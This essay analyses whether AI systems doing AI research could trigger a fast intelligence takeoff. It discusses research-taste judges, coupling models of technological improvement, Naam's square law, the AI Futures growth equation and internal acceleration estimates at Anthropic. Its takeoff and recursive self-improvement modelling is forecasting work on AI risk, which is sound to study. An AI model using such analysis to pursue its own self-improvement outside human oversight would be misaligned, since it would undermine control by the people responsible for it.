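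|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.78 | 2.0 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.88 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.51 | 2.51 |

With no ability to rank ideas, it would take about 28 tests to reach 2.0. A judge that is right only 60% of the time therefore cuts the number of tests by nearly two thirds. With a judge that is right 77% of the time, 10 tests get close to the result of testing all 100 ideas.

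This example illustrates the formula and does not estimate research productivity. The 60% and 77% from *TASTE* measure agreement about clear cases, while the formula requires the accuracy of picking the truly better of two random ideas. The formula can also overestimate how well a judge ranks a long list. It converts the 61.3% that Zheng and colleagues measured into a correlation of about 0.35, but when they asked models to rank longer lists, the rank correlation was only about 0.23.

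Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured the saving in a working agent. They modified the agent by Toledo and colleagues so that it wrote 15 candidate programs at each step, and a language model picked one to run. The same model, with 27 billion weights, wrote the candidates and chose between them, so the comparison with a random choice isolates the value of its judgement. Each run had 24 hours on one graphics processor, with 20 tasks and ten runs per task. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the average scores were:

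| How the agent chose a candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Model's judgement | 0.711 |
| Model's judgement after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Ran all 15 and kept the best, with 14 runs free | 0.748 |

Judgement alone therefore gave about 42% of the improvement available from better choices at each step. Runs guided by judgement also reached the random version's final score in just under 15 hours, more than a third less time than the random version took. The effect is probably real but not large. On a randomly chosen task, a guided run beat an unguided one about 59% of the time, and the confidence interval only just excludes 50%.

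The pilot experiments captured about 70% of the available improvement, but they did so by testing ideas rather than predicting which would work. In a separate trial on pairs of programs, three frontier models were right 65% to 67% of the time from reading alone, and five minutes of pilot experiments raised accuracy to 79%. An agent's initial hunches matter less when it can run small tests in a few minutes, but more when those tests are misleading, as they often were in architecture search.

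### Choosing experiments over a whole project

A researcher also has to interpret results and decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on this with eight unpublished tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test described experiments in words, and a coding agent carried them out within a budget of 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same budget, and the best attempt became the baseline. Every participant used the same coding agent, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

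The best expert needed about 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. For GPT-4, the ratio was 0.03. Opus 5.5's result is the best for a model in any of these comparisons, and the solutions to the tasks weren't online. But the ratio combines what a model knows beforehand with what it learns from results, and the tasks had quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the ratio for an earlier model, Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

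They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these projects, given the earlier experiments and scores from the same run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. No method could get the error below about 0.21, because training and scoring vary randomly. The best models closed roughly half of the gap between these two errors.

Some of that accuracy presumably came from the earlier results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) measures their value more directly, using over 2,600 records of experiments on language models. Knowledge from past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. It also made the best gain from an automated search 15.8% larger, for the same number of experiments. An agent's proposals can therefore become better informed as it works, even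 if its weights never change.

The experts in *TasteVal* were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Most of the more successful ones combined published methods, and a few changed one of those methods. None contained a component missing from the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs or any of the human experts' submissions.

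## How complexity slows trial and error

The best submissions in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests mostly combined published methods, and a combination works only if its parts suit each other. For example, a new optimiser may need a different learning rate. The more dependencies like this a system has, the less likely a random change to one part is to improve the whole.

An agent that tries changes and keeps the ones that score well doesn't need the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought essential. But its progress could slow as AI systems get more complicated, because helpful changes may become rarer.

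### Redesigning one part at a time

The cost of making a product tends to fall as manufacturers gain experience, typically by about 20% each time the total number produced doubles. One explanation is that people on the shop floor try new techniques at random and keep the cheaper ones. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) traces this idea to Muth (1986). In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) worked out what happens when a product's parts depend on one another.

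Their imaginary product has n parts, each with its own cost. Changing any part affects the costs of d parts, counting itself. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the d parts whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw new costs at random for all of them.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep the change. Otherwise go back to the old design.

This is a very pure form of blind variation with selection. "Cost" can stand for any measure where lower is better and the parts' contributions add up.

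In the simplest case, d = 1 and new costs are drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If a part costs c, the chance that a new draw is lower is also c, and a successful draw halves the cost on average. A part that costs 0.5 improves on average once every two attempts, but one that costs 0.01 improves once every hundred. After t attempts, the average cost is 1/(1 + t).

With d linked parts, all the new costs together have to beat all the old ones. If the old costs add up to C, and C is at most 1, the chance of this is

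C^d / d!

If every part costs 0.1, a change that affects one part succeeds one time in 10, a change that affects three succeeds about one time in 220, and a change that affects five succeeds one time in 3,840. The gap widens as the product improves. When all the costs halve, the chance of success falls by half for a change that affects one part, but by a factor of 32 for a change that affects five.

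Over many attempts, the total cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part, and equals 1 for evenly spread draws. If γd = 1, the exponent is 1, so ten times as many attempts cut the cost tenfold. If γd = 5, the exponent is 0.2, so the same increase cuts the cost by only 37%, and a tenfold cut takes 100,000 times as many attempts. The typical 20% fall in cost per doubling corresponds to a γd of about 3.

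The exponent sets the long-run rate of improvement, and it depends on how many parts each change affects, not on the total number of parts, n. A product with more parts takes longer to reach that rate. Allen and Greaves emphasised how many different structures the brain contains. In this model, that kind of complexity slows improvement much less than tight coupling, where a change to one part affects many others.

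The parts of a real product differ in how tightly coupled they are, and the most tightly coupled part eventually limits how fast the whole product improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated a product with seven parts in which one part could improve only through changes that affected at least four parts at once. Every other part could improve through a change that affected two or fewer. The most tightly coupled part came to account for most of the total cost, and the total stayed flat for long periods between occasional sudden drops.

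### How knowledge changes the model

McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better than their random one. How much better depends on what the designer knows. If it can recognise nine out of ten bad redesigns without testing them, each of its trials is worth ten random ones. With an exponent of 0.2, this reduces the cost to 63% of what random search would have reached, but doesn't change the exponent. If the designer instead knows how to adjust the linked parts to suit a change, fewer of them depend on luck, which is like reducing d. Going from d = 5 to d = 4 raises the exponent from 0.2 to 0.25, which halves the cost after a million attempts, and the advantage keeps growing with more attempts.

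The random designer also ignores the current design when it draws new costs, whereas research agents usually edit the best program so far. Suppose instead that each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice the current cost. Half of all attempts then succeed, however good the part already is, and the average attempt cuts the cost by a quarter. After 20 attempts, the average cost is 0.3% of the original, compared with 4.8% when new costs ignore the old one. Coupling also slows improvement less. If a change affects five parts that cost the same, half of the attempts still succeed, and the average attempt cuts their combined cost by about 10%.

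This version is too optimistic, since it assumes that equally large percentage improvements will always be available. But it shows that trial and error doesn't have to produce a steep power law. The slowdown depends on whether small edits are less likely to improve a good design than a bad one.

### Evidence from patents

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether coupling slows improvement in 27 real technologies, including batteries, wind power and CT scanners, whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. To estimate coupling, they counted occurrences of six words that patents tend to use when one part causes trouble for another. Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these words improved faster, and the correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56.

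A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about a third of the variation in improvement rates, but the word count is a crude measure. Basnet and Magee found that "prevent" can refer to a side effect, such as a leaking capacitor that damages its neighbours, but that "problem" sometimes refers only to slow performance. Patents in a field that improves slowly for other reasons may also mention more problems.

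*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* objects to the random-search models mainly because they leave out science. Fleming and Sorenson (2004) had already studied what science adds in *Science as a map in technological search*, which treats invention as a search through combinations of components. Scientific knowledge could lead inventors more directly to useful combinations, rule out dead ends, and give them a reason to continue after failures. They argued that this helps most when the components are tightly coupled, and their patent analysis supported the argument.

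A companion article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, gives two examples. In an inkjet printer, the chemistry of the ink, the layout of the heating elements and the shape of the electrical signal all affect one another. Several large organisations spent millions on the idea and got only fragile, unreliable machines. Hewlett-Packard succeeded after its researchers studied the physics of superheated liquids. Lord Corporation was trying to make a damper with adjustable resistance when one of its engineers calculated that the fluids it was working on would be impractical even at their best. The company switched to magnetic fluids, which worked.

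Edison did well with much less theory. He tried about 1,000 combinations of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb shape for the electric light, and he could judge each one by how long it stayed lit. According to the article, this approach needs variations that take few resources to produce and accurate tests of their value. *AutoML-Zero* also had both. Drug companies that screen huge numbers of compounds have often lacked an accurate test, because results in simple cell cultures poorly predict what a drug will do in a patient.

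The article also reports that inventions guided by science are twice as important, on average, as those that recombine loosely coupled parts, judging by patent citations. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of science, because tightly coupled designs may lead to bigger breakthroughs anyway. Patents also mostly omit failures, so they can't show how many attempts science saved. Still, if Fleming and Sorenson are right, a language model's knowledge should help most when it changes tightly coupled parts of a training method. Its changes should outperform random working changes by more there than when it changes isolated settings.

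### Naam's square law

The writer Ramez Naam thought improving AI would get harder so quickly that self-improvement would slow to a stop. Gwern quotes his argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam started from computational chemistry, where problems were still hard even though computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. Even the field's fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the problem. If designing a mind of intelligence N is also an N² problem, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

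The 70% seems to come from taking a square root. An AI at level 2 can do two units of design work, which is enough for a mind of level √2, or about 1.41. That is about 70% of 2. But by the same rule, makers at level 1 can do one unit of work, which is enough only for a mind of level 1, so they couldn't have built the level 2 AI.

To make the argument consistent, assume that the makers at level 1 did build an AI at level 2. This took 2² = 4 units of work, so a mind at level I can do 4I units, and

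next level = √(4I) = 2√I

The AI at level 2 then builds one at level 2.83, which builds one at 3.36, then 3.67, then 3.83. Each AI is better than the one before, but the levels approach 4 and never pass it, so there is no explosion.

In a follow-up post, Naam used a reader's chart that does assume makers at level 1 can build level 2. It showed growth levelling off for almost every kind of difficulty that rises faster than in proportion to N, and he concluded that no runaway occurs. But the ceiling can be very high. If the difficulty is N^k and the makers can build level 2, the ceiling is 2^(k/(k−1)):

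| Difficulty of designing level N | Ceiling, with the makers at 1 |
|---|---|
| N³ | 2.83 |
| N² | 4 |
| N^1.5 | 8 |
| N^1.1 | 2,048 |

With k = 1.1, it takes 25 generations to pass level 1,000. Growth eventually levels off, but that would hardly reassure anyone worried about a takeoff. Naam chose the square law by analogy with chemistry, and nobody has measured k for designing minds. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which also depends on quantities that nobody knows precisely.

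### Copies, computers and approximate answers

Gwern points out that an AI can't be stuck designing something less intelligent than itself, since it can copy itself. This removes the 70% problem without any recalibration. It also suggests that a successor's design doesn't have to start from scratch. Suppose the AI at level 2 keeps the 4 units of work that went into its own design and adds 8 of its own. The total of 12 is enough to reach level √12, about 3.46. The next AI reaches 5.09 and the one after that 6.80, and the gain per step approaches 2. The square law still holds, but there is no longer a ceiling of 4. Growth is steady instead of explosive, and each gain is a smaller percentage than the last.

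Gwern's other main objection to the square law is that Naam holds computing power fixed. An AI that needs more work to design its successor could run on more computers. If each design starts from scratch under the recalibrated law, doubling from level 2 to 4 takes twice as much computation as the makers needed for their own doubling, going from 4 to 8 takes four times as much, and the tenth doubling takes 512 times as much. Returns diminish severely, but there is no ceiling unless the supply of computers runs out.

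He also questions the analogy with hard computing problems, because the famous results about their difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Similarly, an agent improving a training method only needs a better method than the one it has. This is a good reason not to borrow a difficulty law from chemistry, but it doesn't show that better training methods are easy to find.

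Finally, Gwern argues that small advantages compound. He estimates that a leading chess program in 2016 would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and therefore 99.8% of five-game matches. The example is about how much a small advantage matters in a contest, while Naam was writing about how quickly the advantage grows. It still bears on Naam's conclusion because an AI that stops improving at four times its makers' level could have an enormous effect.

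### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues for diminishing returns without relying on a particular law. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects research productivity to fall in AI too, even if AI systems do the research, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

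In McNerney and colleagues' model, ideas get harder to find because fewer random redesigns beat a design as it improves. But they say that γ, which helps set the exponent, depends partly on how effective the inventors are. Better researchers might therefore work through ideas faster and also change how quickly ideas get harder to find. Thorstad is probably right that AI researchers would also face diminishing returns, but the historical rates come from human researchers and may not apply to AI.

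His semiconductor example also shows that progress can be very fast even while research productivity falls. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, because companies kept putting more people and money into the work. Thorstad considers this growth in inputs unsustainable, and it may be for human researchers. But AI researchers could increase their own numbers and abilities, which might be enough to sustain progress. In the growth model of AI research that *The AI explosion might never happen* discusses, progress speeds up if the returns to software research exceed a threshold and fizzles out if they don't.

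Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance, including in chess ratings. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Each extra 400 points on chess's Elo scale multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

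He grants that diminishing returns may not prevent AI research from going modestly beyond current knowledge. He doubts that growth can continue over several orders of magnitude, because even a slow decline in productivity adds up over that range. This is a reasonable argument against extrapolating an explosion indefinitely, but a much weaker one against a takeoff that stops well above human level.

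### How tightly coupled neural networks are

In McNerney and colleagues' model, a change gives the linked parts new costs at random. A neural network's weights are also very tightly coupled, so putting one trained network's middle layers into another would usually ruin both networks' work. But after each change in the outer loop, gradient descent in the inner loop adjusts all the weights to suit the new design. An engineer who changes part of a car's braking system has no comparable procedure for redesigning everything the change affects.

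The remaining coupling is between choices in the outer loop, such as the architecture, data and settings, and designers have some control over it. Basnet and Magee describe how chip designers isolate components from one another, which side effects such as heat make much harder in machines that handle a lot of power. Normalisation layers do something similar in neural networks by rescaling the signals between layers, so that a change in one layer is less likely to disrupt the next.

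Research agents' results suggest that many of these choices are loosely coupled. Autoresearch's simple strategy matched the most elaborate agent in Zou and colleagues' tests, which would have been unlikely if most improvements required several changes at once. Opus's best training recipe in Si and colleagues' experiments also combined several different changes.

But some tasks look tightly coupled. Autoresearch did badly where few single changes helped, and in *AutoML-Zero* half-right programs for linear regression presumably scored no better than wrong ones. GPT-5's new pre-training algorithms did worse on average than its changes to settings, perhaps because people had tuned the existing settings for the old algorithms. Bugs and bad ideas could explain that result just as well.

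Gains that researchers measure separately may not add up when the changes are combined. Suppose a training script has a loss of 3.28. A new schedule lowers it to 3.25, and a new normalisation layer, tested with the old schedule, lowers it to 3.26. If the two changes are independent, using both should give 3.23. If both work by preventing the same instability, the result may be no better than 3.25. If the new layer needs the old schedule, the result may be worse than either change alone.

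Testing ten changes individually and in every pair takes 56 runs, including one with no changes. At six hours each, the runs would take two weeks on one machine. They would also need repeating because the scores are noisy. Measuring how two changes interact requires comparing four scores, rather than the two needed to measure the effect of one change, so it takes twice as many repeats to reach the same precision.

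The effect of a change can also depend on the size of the network. Agents usually experiment on small models because the runs are short, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Agents could then improve small models steadily while finding fewer and fewer changes that also help large ones.

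## What each answer implies for a fast takeoff

Even if helpful changes get rarer, AI research could speed up, because each improvement may make the agents better researchers. Whether it speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model in December 2025 that puts both effects into one equation. The equation covers blind and informed research, which differ mainly in the size of one exponent.

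### Taste, throughput and difficulty

The model measures progress by software efficiency, S. When S doubles, a company can train an equally capable AI with half the computing power. The speed of progress depends on research effort, which is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput. Throughput is the number of useful experiments a team can run in a given time with the compute it has. Taste is skill at choosing experiments that turn out to be worth running, so a team with twice the taste makes the same progress with half as many experiments. The equation is:

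increase in S per year = S^(1−β) × taste × throughput

β measures how fast improvements get harder to find, so it is the complexity brake expressed as a number. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(−β) × taste × throughput. If β = 1 and research effort never changes, a tenfold gain in S cuts the growth rate to a tenth.

But better AI should increase research effort. The full model follows this in detail, including which human researchers AI replaces and when. A drastic simplification is to assume that taste grows in proportion to S^τ and throughput in proportion to S^φ, while the stock of computers stays fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to

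S^(τ + φ − β)

so growth speeds up only if τ + φ is greater than β. The table shows some examples with β = 1, where the first doubling of S takes a year.

| τ + φ | Growth rate after a tenfold gain in S | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A tenth of the original | 2 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | About a third | 1.4 years | 75 years |
| 1 | Unchanged | 1 year | 10 years |
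| 1.3 | Doubled | 0.8 years | 4.7 years |

Modest changes in the exponents change the result enormously, and nobody has measured the exponents well. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of recent forecasts, Zvi similarly warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the predicted dates dramatically.

Every row of the table assumes that ideas get harder to find, including the row in which growth doubles, so that assumption doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. According to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas probably do get harder to find. They treat this as a reason to think an explosion less likely, which is fair, since a higher β makes the condition harder to meet.

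### If the search is blind

A blind proposer has no foresight for better AI to improve, so τ is about zero. Better AI can still increase throughput by writing code that crashes less often. For example, the agent by Toledo and colleagues made 19% more valid submissions with a newer model, which is like getting extra attempts without using more resources.

Law argues in *Theory-Free Takeoff* that AI progresses through trial and error, not scientific revolutions, and that building even a godlike AI doesn't require science. The equation allows such a takeoff only if φ is greater than β without help from taste, meaning that throughput grows faster than the problems get harder.

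The usual objection is that experiments need computers as well as researchers. A million agents can write a million training scripts overnight, but they can't run them all on the same processors. The AI Futures model represents this with a formula that economists often use for inputs that are poor substitutes for each other:

throughput = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C stands for compute and L for coding labour, both measured relative to today and adjusted for diminishing returns. Ten times the compute counts as 10^0.65, or about 4.5, because researchers learn less per unit of compute from larger experiments. Ten times the labour counts as √10, or about 3.2, because people and agents working in parallel get in each other's way. The central estimate of ρ is −0.155. The share α determines how much compute matters, and 0.7 is a convenient example value.

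| Change | Throughput compared with today |
|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times the labour | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 times the labour | 4.1 |
| Unlimited labour | 10 |
| 10 times the compute, same labour | 2.7 |

With these numbers, multiplying compute by 10 helps more than multiplying labour by 1,000, and no amount of labour speeds up research more than tenfold. That limit is very sensitive to α, though, and the model's developers give a 90% range of 2 to 201 for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research. At the bottom of that range, the compute bottleneck would rule out most fast takeoffs, while at the top it would hardly matter at first.

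Agents are currently limited by human input as well as compute. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal study at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. By August 2026, employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees, but the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If research agents waited that much, eliminating the wait would give them five times as much working time. By the formula, this would raise throughput by only about a quarter, because the agents would soon be waiting for processors instead.

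The best reply to the compute objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If S doubles, the same training run takes half as much compute, so the same processors can run twice as many. If this applies to every experiment and labour keeps up, throughput grows as S^0.65 under the model's diminishing returns, so φ = 0.65. With β = 1, a tenfold gain in S then reduces the growth rate to 45% of its original level, compared with 10% if the compute needed per experiment never fell. Blind research would still slow down in that case, but it would speed up if β were below 0.65.

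This reply works only if results from small models carry over to large ones. Otherwise, researchers have to test changes on models nearly as large as the best ones. Companies also tend to use savings from better software to train more capable models. In the extreme case, the compute needed for a useful experiment never falls and φ is close to zero.

Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, thinks that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has suddenly become very good. In his view, AI succeeds there by solving many relatively easy problems with "incredible persistence" and other superhuman abilities. Persistence is most useful when each attempt is quick to check. A computer can check a formal proof in far less time than it takes to train a language model, and an incorrect proof won't pass by luck. Some problems in AI research are similar, such as making code run faster without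 changing its output, but many others require a training run.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that fast checking also matters for training. An AI can generate many maths problems with answers, keep those that pass the check, and use them to train the next model. In a virtual environment with built-in rewards, it can practise billions of times, much as AlphaZero learned chess in four hours. In other areas, progress may need data from people or the physical world, or a new method that learns from far fewer examples. Blind research could then advance very quickly in mathematics and coding but make little progress on tasks that can't be scored automatically.

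### If the search is informed

With an informed proposer, τ can be greater than zero, so growth can speed up even if throughput grows more slowly than problems get harder. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a short argument from an online discussion, goes further and proposes that taste could run away by itself:

1. The best human researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of a researcher at the 90th percentile, depending on the field.
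2. Their brains are about the same size, and they have similar genes and amounts of experience, so small differences in a mind can make a large difference to taste.
3. Nothing suggests that the best people are near a limit. A human population trillions of times larger would include researchers at least ten times better still, and AI systems can differ from one another far more than people do.
4. Better taste reduces the number of experiments needed for a given amount of progress.
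5. If AI researchers can double their taste, then double it again in less time, progress accelerates until something stops it.

The first step may exaggerate how much researchers differ. In the AI Futures model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, which implies about 2.2 times the taste of one at the 90th percentile. The "very best" may be rarer than one in a thousand, but 2.2 is far below ten. Differences in what researchers achieve also reflect luck, funding and good colleagues, which are hard to separate from taste.

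Steps two and three make a good case that people are not close to the limit. They don't show how easy it is to build something better, and finding good minds in a population trillions of times larger is itself an example of blind variation. The final step requires a high τ, meaning that each improvement in software brings a large improvement in taste. A researcher could accept that superhuman taste is possible and still think τ is small.

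If taste rises by a factor of 3.7 over 3.1 standard deviations, as in the AI Futures figures, each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.5. For τ to equal 1, every doubling of S would have to raise AI taste by 1.6 standard deviations of human ability. After six doublings, the AI would be almost ten standard deviations better than when it started, which is far more than any difference between people. Nobody knows whether the factor of 1.5 would still apply over so large a gap.

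With one developer's inputs, the AI Futures model gives a 38% chance that taste grows fast enough to cause a runaway without any contribution from throughput. This figure summarises that developer's uncertainty and isn't a measurement. A more cautious reply in the discussion of the "Tastularity" estimated that allowing for taste might raise the exponent relating better algorithms to AI research labour from 1.0 to 1.3. The gain in total research effort would be smaller if experiments were short of compute.

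The same reply suggested improving taste by training AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, more than any person could learn from, and then skipping experiments whose results it can already predict. The fine-tuned judges of research ideas described earlier are a small version of this, and training greatly improved their accuracy.

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about exploration in AI, objects that people and AI systems have to acquire taste from experiments, either by running them or by reading about them. Taste is also partly specific to the problems it came from, so it gradually becomes less useful as a field moves on to new ones. An AI could absorb all the textbooks and interviews with experts, but that would improve its taste only once.

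This seems right, and it fits the finding that the judges trained by Mule and colleagues did much worse on newer ideas from other fields.

But the objection doesn't rule out a takeoff. Suppose taste is a stock of knowledge that grows with each experiment and loses a fixed share of its value each year. If the stock adjusts quickly, taste is proportional to throughput. Then τ = φ, and growth speeds up when 2φ is greater than β. Each experiment in effect counts twice, because it produces progress and also improves the choice of later experiments. With φ = 0.65 and β = 1, a tenfold gain in S doubles the growth rate.

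Now suppose that taste goes out of date faster when the field moves faster, so that the share lost each year is proportional to the growth rate. Growth still speeds up when 2φ is greater than β, but a tenfold gain in S makes it only 1.4 times as fast. If throughput doesn't grow, progress slows in both versions. In this second version, taste keeps rising because it goes out of date more slowly as the field slows, but with β = 1 a tenfold gain in S still cuts the growth rate to about a third. So Sourbut's objection is strong against a runaway based on taste alone, but much weaker against one in which agents can also run more experiments.

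### How long each test takes

Blind research can be faster than informed research if its ideas are quicker to test. Suppose that one in 1,000 blind changes helps and that each takes a minute to test. One machine then finds an improvement about every 17 hours. If an informed researcher's ideas work half the time but each needs a two-week training run, that researcher finds an improvement about every four weeks. If the improvements are equally large, the blind search makes progress about 40 times as fast.

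The informed proposer would easily beat the blind one if both had the one-minute test. But tests take very different amounts of time in different parts of AI research. *AutoML-Zero* could test thousands of tiny programs a second on one processor core, while a change to how a frontier model learns over months of training may take months to evaluate. So we can't estimate a search's speed well from whether it is blind or informed unless we also know how long its tests take.

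The length of the tests also limits how fast growth can get. In the last row of the first table, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. If this continued forever, there would be infinitely many doublings in 5.3 years. But the 20th doubling would take a week and the 30th less than a day, which is impossible if every improvement needs a month-long training run before it can help with the next.

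Toby Ord examines this limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. Growth can head towards infinity at a particular date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and he finds such growth harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He also thinks people have neglected a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

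A takeoff can be fast without infinite or even accelerating growth. If S already doubled every two months when AI systems took over the research, ten doublings at a constant pace would take 20 months. With β = 1 and τ + φ = 0.9, each doubling would take longer than the last, but ten would take only 28 months. The starting speed can therefore matter as much as whether τ + φ exceeds β.

### Measures of acceleration at AI companies

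The best current figures on the starting speed come from inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks show what AI systems can do but not how much they speed up AI development. The companies' internal figures measure several different things, which are easy to confuse.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If all tasks happened one after another, and Claude finished its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with much of the rest, or smaller if the work Claude leads isn't what limits the company's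 progress.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam relies on OpenAI's records of how often its AI systems completed internal research tasks without human help. They managed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the length of task they could finish alone 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes, with no clear improvement in July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a length of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own coding tasks. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks a gap this large shows that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest.

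He is probably right about that, and it is good evidence that AI can't yet run long projects alone. It is weaker evidence about speed, because an assistant that needs frequent help can still save researchers a lot of time. In the same post, he mentions that Anthropic's chart showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks and completing none autonomously.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are often bad at judging how much a tool helps them. But even if they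 were accurate, 12 times the labour would raise throughput by a factor of only 1.4 with the example numbers above.

The pace of improvement across Anthropic is closer to what the equation describes. METR studied that pace for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi (2026) quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

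Earlier estimates were lower. Zvi reports that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. The later rise to 1.9 doesn't necessarily mean research sped up in between, since METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of twice the old one.

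Growth in S may have sped up even more than growth in the index did. If the index rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute (training compute multiplied by S), part of its rise comes from larger training runs. Suppose, for illustration, that software and compute each used to supply half of the rise. If the index then rises 1.9 times as fast while compute's contribution stays the same, software's contribution must grow to 2.8 times its former size.

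There are also reasons to think the index exaggerates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own warnings. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would like.

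These figures undermine one of the arguments Noahpinion attributes to Naam, that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. That was a reasonable reading of public data in September, but the METR report has since provided fairly good evidence of acceleration at one company.

### From a faster pace to a takeoff

A doubling of the pace doesn't show that τ + φ is greater than β. A useful assistant might double researchers' output once, and progress could then slow down again as problems got harder. With β = 1 and τ + φ = 0.5, for example, a doubled pace would fall back to its original level after S had grown fourfold. To find out whether τ + φ is greater than β, one has to know whether the pace keeps rising as the AI improves, and how much of the rise comes from extra staff and computers.

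Naam argues that it won't keep rising without a breakthrough. By his calculation, the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. If "strength" here means τ + φ as a fraction of β, τ + φ is 0.1 to 0.2 when β = 1, and a tenfold gain in S would cut the growth rate to about a seventh of its previous value. He stresses that better data are needed and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

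METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against a rapid slowdown. But METR isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy comes close to testing whether growth will keep accelerating. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it requires AI to contribute substantially to a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would accelerate progress further. This second requirement is roughly the claim that τ + φ is greater than β.

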